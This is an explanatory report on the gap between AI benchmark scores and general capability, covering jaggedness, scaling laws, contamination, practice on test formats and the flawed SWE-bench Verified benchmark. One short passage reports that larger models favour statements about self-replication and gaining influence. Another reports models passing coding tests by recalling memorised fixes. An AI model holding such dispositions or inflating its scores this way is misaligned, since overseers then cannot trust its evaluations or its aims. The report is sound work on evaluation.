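# Robustness, Common Sense and Steerability: What AI Benchmark Scores Leave Unproven

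## What benchmarks measure and what the three gaps are

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and the scores have risen fast for several years. Researchers disagree about how much that rise reveals about the models' abilities, because a model can do very well on hard tests and still get easy things wrong.

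The hardest tests of AI now include some of the most famous problems in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. This statement about the distribution of prime numbers had resisted proof since 1859, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result after several independent checking programs had accepted it. A few weeks earlier,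 OpenAI had released an AI proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. That hypothesis set a minimum time for solving a standard logic problem, and many other results in computer science depended on it, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published four days after Alpöge's announcement, presents a set of questions that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them (four). Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). Models from several companies get these wrong. The best models now answer 96% to 98% of the set correctly on a single try, but the errors that remain are odd for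 systems that can help to prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to a 2023 paper on office workers that described a "jagged technological frontier". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, two days after a leading model had given him the answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. People are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from people's.

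### How developers make and score a model

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which a good model gives "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next.

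The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly the units of its network affect one another. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters, and the company has not revealed the sizes of its more recent models. Training sets these numbers. A separate program gives the model a passage with the last word missing, compares the model's guess with the real word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

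Text prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so developers train the model further, in a stage called post-training. They teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, partly by paying people to choose the best of several answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to a good result. Many models now also work as agents, which use tools such as a browser, files or a database over many steps. An early mistake can then cause later steps to fail.

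*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and treats each one as a task and a metric that together stand for some ability. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the task is to give a short answer, the metric is an exact match with the correct number, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model that matches the answer key on 940 of 1,000 problems scores 94%. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review used exact matching for at least part of the score. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a lead of a point or two on the rest could easily be noise.

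Accuracy on one pass through a test also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same problems each time. Suppose two models both score 90% on a test of 1,000 problems. One gets the same 900 right every time and the same 100 wrong. The other gets each problem right nine times in ten, and nobody can predict which attempts will fail. Someone deciding what work to hand over would much prefer the first model, because they could find out which problems it gets wrong and avoid giving it those.

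Inferring an ability from performance on a task also depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. In the review, 53% of the benchmarks came with some evidence of construct validity.

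### Three gaps

Robustness means performing equally well when the input or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Consistency, getting the same result when the same task runs again, is the simplest case because nothing has changed. The Yale Review gives an example of the wider problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit small. He has 190 kiwis, since the small ones still count, but a solver that subtracts them gets 185. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tried did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. Those models are now old, so the finding is more useful as an illustration of the failure than as a measure of today's systems.

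Common-sense reasoning means using everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that the question does not state. Suppose someone has to get a birthday cake across town and asks whether to cycle or take the bus, adding that cycling is ten minutes faster. Cycling is the better choice on the stated facts, but most people would recommend the bus because they know the cake could easily be damaged on a bicycle.

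Steerability is how closely a user can get a model's output to match what they want, across many different requests. For example, a user asks for a slightly more formal version of an email to a landlord, and the model returns something that reads like a solicitor's letter, without the friendly line about the garden. The model was right to change the formality but changed it far too much, and it also changed something the user wanted to keep.

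Each answer would need a different repair. The model can do the kiwi sum but does it only some of the time, so deleting the remark about size, or simply trying again, might be enough. Neither would fix the cake answer, but a reminder that the cake has to arrive in one piece probably would. A model that recommends cycling may well answer correctly when asked outright whether cakes survive bicycle rides. It has the fact but doesn't apply it unprompted. With the email, the model could restate the request perfectly and have all the facts it needs, yet still overshoot, because the difficulty lies in how much to change. A developer could fix any one of these problems without fixing the other two.

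Real errors are harder to classify than these examples. A model that counts the steamless mugs correctly on three tries out of four has a robustness problem, but one that cannot make out steam in a photograph has a vision problem, which is not one of the three gaps. Kelly and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers on their benchmark came from errors in visual perception. A wrong answer to an easy question is therefore weak evidence about robustness or common sense until someone works out why the model got it wrong.

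### What "general capability" can mean

General capability is the ability to do well across tasks and conditions that nobody selected or trained for in advance. People who argue about whether models have it often mean different things by it, so evidence that would settle the question for one person can be irrelevant to another.

Some people mean a high average score across many tests. Benchmark scores are the natural evidence for this, and more varied benchmarks make that evidence stronger. On this reading, a few silly mistakes hardly matter, just as one bad paper does not ruin a strong student's record.

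Others mean breadth without surprising weaknesses, which depends on the lowest results and how far they fall below the rest, not on the average. Morris and colleagues measure a model's general level and its unevenness separately. They take the model's result on a task, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's results spread. On AIME, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it was 1.02 below. The mean of the two figures, 0.49, is the model's general level. Their spread around that mean, 1.50, is the paper's jaggedness index.

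The later Gemini 3 Pro has a mean of 1.38 and an index of 0.91, so its results are both better and more even. The paper uses these two tasks only to illustrate the method, and two are far too few to judge either model. The human comparison groups also differ, since the one for AIME is made up of experts. Evenness alone is not worth much, because a model that was equally bad at everything would get a perfect index of zero. The method also caps each result, at three standard deviations in the paper's example, so a model far above people on every task would get an index of zero even if its results still differed between tasks.

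The most demanding reading of a benchmark score is that the system will succeed dependably in new conditions. A high average is weak evidence of that if the test questions all resemble the training material. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this on a small scale. Bhatia trained a tiny language model on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, a grid of sliding tiles that the player has to put in order. The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 random boards. The puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements, so memorisation does not explain the result.

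Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same with a board that was already solved. The model put more than 97% probability on its opening mistakes, so its confidence could not be used to detect them. It failed because it had seen almost no easy puzzles. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A test made of random boards would have missed the failure for the same reason. A model can therefore score 99.9% on a fair random sample and still fail the easiest case. This result doesn't show how often large commercial models fail in this way, since they learn from vastly more varied material. To find out how a model handles new conditions, testers have to change the conditions on purpose or watch the model do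 real work.

The Riemann proof does not settle the matter on any of these readings. It shows the best a model can do, and mathematics is unusually well suited to a system that performs at that level only some of the time. When OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The low success rate does not detract from the solutions, because a proof has to come out right only once and a proof checker can discard the bad attempts. Somebody who asks an agent to pay an invoice has no comparable way to discard bad attempts.

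### The claim and the opposing view

This report examines the claim that more parameters and higher benchmark scores do not by themselves establish general capability. The claim is about evidence, so it is consistent with larger models being better than smaller ones and with current models being extraordinarily capable.

An essay in The Yale Review argues that the strange failures have persisted as AI systems have progressed, and that benchmark results rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. It cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. Morris and colleagues likewise describe jaggedness as a structural property of current designs and of how developers scale them, although in their example it shrinks from one Gemini model to the next.

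That example gives some support to the opposing view, that the gaps are closing as models improve and each list of failures soon goes out of date. Fortnow, for instance, described weaknesses in 2022 that turned out not to be permanent limits of the technology. He wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and he thought the field was a long way from a system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he "failed to imagine" that within five years models would be finding the proofs themselves.

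Both sides can accept all of these examples, but they disagree about whether the gaps are closing as a whole or one example at a time. Once a failure such as 9.11 against 9.9 becomes famous, developers can train models specifically to avoid it, so its disappearance is little evidence about the failures nobody has posted yet. If the gaps are closing as a whole, people should find it increasingly hard to write new easy questions that the best models get wrong. In May and June of 2026, Kelly and colleagues could still find enough such questions for a benchmark. But they kept a question if just one of five models missed it at least once in four tries, and one of the five was a small, cheap model.

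## What larger models reliably improve, and what scaling laws leave open

The main reason to expect the gaps to close as a whole is that language models have improved with size in a very regular way. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to this pattern, and they work well for predicting how a model's error in guessing the next bit of text falls as its parameters, training data or computing power grow. Predicting general capability requires two more inferences, first from better guessing to higher scores on tasks, and then from those scores to performance on tasks that nobody has tested.

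### What a scaling law predicts

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual measure of a model's error is its loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a long text. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the token's loss is 0.69, compared with only 0.11 at 90%.

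To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of models, from small to large, on the same kind of data. They measure each model's loss on the same text, which they have kept out of training. The results usually fall close to a curve:

E(F) = αF^(−β)

Here F is the scale, E is the error, α sets the level of the curve and β sets how fast it falls. F can stand for the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training, or FLOPs). Compute is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A developer can therefore use the same compute to train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on a lot of text.

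With a β of 0.10, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.10), or 0.79. A second tenfold increase leaves 63% of the original error, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times the compute. This β is realistic. In one set of models trained for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a hundredfold increase in compute cut the loss on science and engineering questions from 2.45 to 1.56, which implies a β of about 0.10.

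Developers value these curves because they can train a few cheap models and estimate the loss an expensive one will reach before paying to train it. The forecast holds only for the kind of text and the training recipe used to fit the curve.

### A falling average can hide a widening gap

A model can improve faster on some kinds of text than on others. To track this, Held and colleagues fit a separate curve to each group of test material and divide one by the other:

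G(F) = E_treatment(F) / E_baseline(F) = γF^(Δβ)

The baseline is the reference group, usually the one that models handle best, and the treatment is the group compared with it. γ is the treatment's α divided by the baseline's, and Δβ is the baseline's β minus the treatment's. The paper calls this a relative scaling law. If the two groups have the same β, the ratio of their errors does not change with model size.

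If the baseline has a β of 0.10 and the other group has a β of 0.08, ten times the compute cuts the baseline error to 79% of its original size and the other group's error to 83%. Both errors fall, but the ratio of the other group's error to the baseline error grows by about 5% (a factor of 10^0.02). With a million times the compute, the ratio grows by 32%.

Whether the gap is widening depends on how it is measured. If the two errors start at 1.00 and 1.50, ten times the compute lowers them to 0.79 and 1.25. The ratio rises from 1.50 to 1.57, while the difference falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Held and colleagues chose the ratio partly because small differences in loss can greatly affect how useful a large model is. That seems reasonable, but the ratio can grow even when the model improves for everyone.

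They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, using between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs. The gaps between academic subjects narrowed. On MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, models trained on openly licensed text started out 29% worse on the humanities than on science and engineering, and ended within 5%. Models trained on filtered web pages narrowed the same gap only from 21% to 12%, although they nearly closed the gap for the social sciences.

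Results for regional English were more mixed. The researchers compared the models' loss on written English from several countries with their loss on US English. Loss fell for every variety. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with US English narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore, and widened by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigeria and by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lanka. Models trained on the openly licensed text began about equally far behind on Nigerian and Singaporean English, but at 10^20 FLOPs they were 5% behind on Nigerian English and 2% behind on Singaporean English.

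The trends correlated with the number of English speakers online in each country (0.82 to 0.84). Performance improved faster on varieties that were probably more common in the training text. Adding parameters changed the gaps between varieties, whereas giving a small model more text improved performance on every variety by about the same proportion, leaving the gaps almost unchanged.

The paper's last test used statements expressing risky attitudes in an AI system. Larger models put more probability on statements about self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence, but generally not on those about scheming or resisting correction.

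The English gaps are only a few per cent, and these models are tiny by current standards and had no post-training, so the exact slopes may not carry over to commercial systems. The finding that the slopes differ is harder to dismiss, so we can't infer from a single curve for average loss that a particular weakness is shrinking relative to the rest.

### From better prediction to higher scores

Loss changes smoothly, but most benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and every token has to be right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time produces the whole answer only 12% of the time. At 95% per token that rises to 36%, and at 99% to 82%. Steady improvement on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score, which would have been hard to predict from the early scores alone.

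*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data on loss and task performance. A linear scaling law fit the data closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Some of that unreliability comes from the tests. When Held and colleagues had models answer MMLU questions by picking a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss on the answers. When they instead scored the probability of each option's letter and full text together, scale explained 61%, and the best accuracy barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.3%. With the new format, they could predict accuracy in two steps, using one curve from compute to loss and an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. The second curve also worked for other developers' models that they had not used to fit it. For MMLU, at least,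 predicted loss is a sound basis for predicting accuracy if the tester chooses the scoring format carefully.

The link between loss and capability is less secure when the training data changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which loss matched capability across different model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stayed the same. But data is one of the things developers have improved most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed to reach the same benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to absorb the bad text along with the good. They also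 point out that much of the value of design work lay in making very large training runs possible.

### Predicting scores across many models

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to predict scores without training any models. They took 77 existing models from 21 families and collected their results on eight benchmarks. A single dimension, roughly a weighted average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models (whether it deserves the name "general ability" is a separate dispute). Within each family for which they knew the training compute, a model's position on this dimension rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

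S ≈ θ log(C) + ν

S is the model's position, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants for its model family. The constants varied a lot between families. Ten times the compute raised S by 0.52 for Meta's Llama 2 models but by only 0.13 for its older OPT models. Compute was therefore a poor guide to how good a model was unless one also knew who had made it and how.

Ruan and colleagues used the benchmark dimensions to accurately predict GPT-4's scores as an agent from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is some of the best evidence that progress on simple tests carries over to more complicated work. However, the method needs weak models' scores on the target task, so it can't make predictions for a task that no model has attempted.

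Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can hope for, after post-training, from a given amount of initial training compute. They used results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. At each level of compute they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, and they call the resulting line a capability boundary. An S-shaped curve describes it well:

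q(z) = y₀ + Lσ(a + bz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), y₀ is the lowest score on the curve and y₀ + L is the highest. The constants a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. At 10^24 FLOPs, the boundary was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions; 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

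Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a boundary fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks it did, and the predicted share of models below the boundary was off by no more than about two percentage points. Mathematics was the clear exception, because new models kept scoring above the old boundary.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Models of the same size could therefore have very different mathematics scores depending on when they were built. Some of that rise may reflect training aimed at the test.

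Training a small model can still take a lot of compute. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10^24 FLOPs, and when Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, the mathematics boundary had advanced mainly at the high-compute end. Even so, size mattered much less for mathematics than for knowledge, probably because a model needs room to store facts, while post-training can teach it to make better use of what it has already stored. Before post-training, the base models were already near the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics and instruction following, which fits this explanation.

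### Scaling now means more than size

Developers today often use "scaling" to mean reinforcement learning, or letting a model reason for longer at run time. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more compute per question without adding parameters. A graph of scores against parameter count leaves out both methods.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that prediction is still the core of progress, and that other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. His loss figures, measured on OpenAI's unpublished code, fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Going from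 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability on the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%, which sounds modest for such a large change in ability.

The timing partly supports Pachocki's view. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, and the breakthroughs in mathematics came during the faster period. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. He also warns that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the figures, and that OpenAI held out only a small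 amount of code for the test.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after its initial training. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, however, so it cannot register what that stage adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

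| Model | Loss after initial training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text but score 22 points apart on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is the strongest counterexample to equating size with ability. OpenAI made it larger, and it predicts text better than the other three models in the table, but both reasoning models score higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

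Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar pattern across companies. From April 2024, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast as before, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning still need a good model to start from, so the two accounts are compatible. Raschka similarly argues that initial training gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model use it.

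Neither account provides a way to forecast particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A developer could forecast very accurately when a model will reach that range and still not know what it will be able to do there.

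### What scale does for robustness

Size can improve robustness directly, though the evidence that isolates its effect is old. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) tested small language models on text altered to mislead them. Larger models tended to resist it better, but the effect was weak, and chance differences between training runs could outweigh a doubling in size. The benefit of size was much clearer when the models were trained on misleading examples. Larger models then learned from fewer examples, ended up more robust, and coped better with a kind of alteration they had not seen in training.

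Without a targeted fix, a rare weakness can survive a large improvement in average loss. Suppose one kind of question makes up one token in 10,000 of the test text, and a model's loss on those tokens is 5 when it ought to be 1. Lowering it to 1 would reduce the average loss by only 0.0004, which is a fifth of the tiny difference between o1 and o3 in the table and too small to see on a graph. Bhatia's puzzle model had this kind of weakness, since failing the easy boards barely raised its average loss.

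A developer who trains a model with ten times the compute on the same kind of data can expect a lower loss and estimate the reduction in advance. Scores on tests of knowledge are also likely to rise. For mathematics, forecasts based on compute alone have tended to be too low. None of these forecasts covers whether the larger model will take the cake into account before recommending the bicycle, or leave the line about the garden in the email. To predict that, someone would have to write a test for each behaviour, run it on models of several sizes and see whether the error rate changes predictably with model size.

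## How a benchmark score can rise without the ability it names

Even a well-chosen test misleads if a model's score can rise without an improvement in the ability being tested. The model may have seen the questions in training, practised that style of question, or picked up a cue that gives the answer away. The marking may also be flawed, or the developer may be selective about which results to publish. Researchers have found examples of all of these and measured how much several of them add to a score.

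### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test questions, or near copies of them, appear in a model's training data. Developers try to filter them out, usually by searching for strings of words or characters that also occur in the benchmark. That catches many exact copies but misses reworded questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for both kinds in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the earlier text. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found near copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a harder test from the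 programming site CodeForces. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same job. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces near copies and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Olmo's reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

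Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the other half of the questions. On TrueDetective, a related test, its score stayed at about 28%. They call this shallow generalization because the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not beyond it. The evidence that the gain stops there is weaker. Random guessing scores about 24% on TrueDetective, so the model could barely do that test even before the training. Training on near copies of MBPP, a coding test, also raised its score on another coding test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

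They then tried a more realistic rate of contamination, with four near copies of each chosen question per 10,000 training examples. Three models gained 10 to 11 points on the MuSR questions that had no copies in the data. But the rate came from an estimate for MBPP, whose exercises are common on the internet, and Spiesberger and colleagues had found no near copies of MuSR questions in the Olmo data they searched. Versions of MuSR questions also made up 5% of the training examples, which is a lot for one benchmark. Contamination can therefore raise scores by about 10 points under these conditions, but we can't simply subtract that amount from published scores.

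Deliberately training a model on test questions has an effect of about the same size. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports on a model trained on 10,000 clean examples mixed with three full copies of six benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. That model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for a model trained on 15,000 clean examples. A third model, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%.

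Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they look for indirect signs that it included the test questions. They can ask a model to recite a test question, or compare its results on old and new questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites an early case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older CodeForces problems and none of ten recent ones.

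### Practising for the test

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any of the test questions. If its training included thousands of multiple-choice questions, it will be better at picking a letter from four options, whatever the subject. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating, since developers have good reason to train models on the kinds of task people will give them, but it makes comparisons unfair when some models have had much more practice than others.

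They studied 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, none of which had been through post-training. For MMLU, the multi-subject exam, and GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, they fitted this formula to the models' accuracy:

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the score from random guessing. A model stays at r until the logarithm of its compute passes the threshold cₑ, and α sets how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal compute, and ε is random noise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose that date because from late 2023 developers' reports began to mention practices such as mixing instructions and answers into the initial training text.

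The newer models scored 7 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same additional questions and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

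Next, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared each older model with a copy that had received the extra practice. The practised copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, leads similar to those of the newer models in the first comparison. They also looked at ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Testers usually score these by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, and on that scoring the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in the MMLU format, the newer models pulled ahead. Leaked questions would be a poor explanation, because they should have helped in both formats.

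This is good evidence that newer models owed much of their MMLU lead to practice with the format. GSM8K is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics problems probably teach some mathematics as well as the format, so older models that caught up after that much practice didn't necessarily have the ability all along. The result also complicates Patel and Han's estimate of how much compute better training data has saved, since some of that data may just have been more like the tests. Once every model had the same practice, the formula based on compute explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%.

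### Cues and imitation

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to his questioner's body language. BERT, an early language model, similarly learned to pick answers in a test about arguments partly from the word "not" and phrases such as "will not". When researchers rewrote the questions to make those cues misleading, models did badly.

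Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, checked 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for this problem. They trained simple statistical programs to predict the correct answer from surface features of the question, such as single words, pairs of words and reading difficulty. These programs can't reason about law or cause and effect, so any success beyond chance means that the wording gives something away. The measure of success was Cohen's kappa:

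κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the program's accuracy and P_e is the accuracy expected from guessing. A program that gets 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%, has a kappa of 0.6. The programs did much better than chance on some of the benchmarks and no better than chance on others.

Whether language models used these cues is less clear. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared how the models did on questions the simple programs got right with how they did on the rest. Some models did better on the first group, which could mean that they relied on the same cues or just that those questions were easier. The pattern was inconsistent, and the researchers call their evidence inconclusive.

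Bhatia's puzzle model shows how training by imitation can produce odd failures even when nothing is wrong with the questions. The model learned by copying the moves of a "teacher" program, and it could solve random boards but not the easiest ones. On 2,996 of the 3,000 test boards, it made every move the teacher would have made. On a well-scrambled board, predicting the teacher's next move is equivalent to solving the puzzle.

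The model could score well on the puzzle and still fail when the board was already solved. In the training data, a special symbol marked the end of every solution. The teacher almost never started from a solved board, so this symbol almost never came right after the starting position. The model had learned to follow a starting position with a move, so it moved a tile instead of ending the solution. A person who could solve the hardest boards would never make that mistake, because people learn the easy ones first.

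### Faulty grading and the end of SWE-bench Verified

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of whether AI could do a programmer's work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it worked and why the company stopped using it. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model was given the report and the code from before the fix, and had to change the code. Hidden tests then checked that the change solved the problem and broke nothing else. Many of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

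By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a good fix that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered things the description had left out. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests checked all three that the programmers' original fix had dealt with.

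OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%. Even so, the faulty tasks make up 82 of the 500. A model that solved every task except these would score 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

A model can get past that limit by remembering the answer, since the projects and their fixes are all public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including one whose hidden tests needed a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this setting was added to the software in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, about what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of the original fixes for some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5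 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

The two problems made each other worse, because a model that had memorised the fix could pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. A gain of a few points near the top might therefore reflect memorisation more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Neither organisation has estimated how many points came from memorisation. OpenAI still considers the early gains a strong sign of progress.

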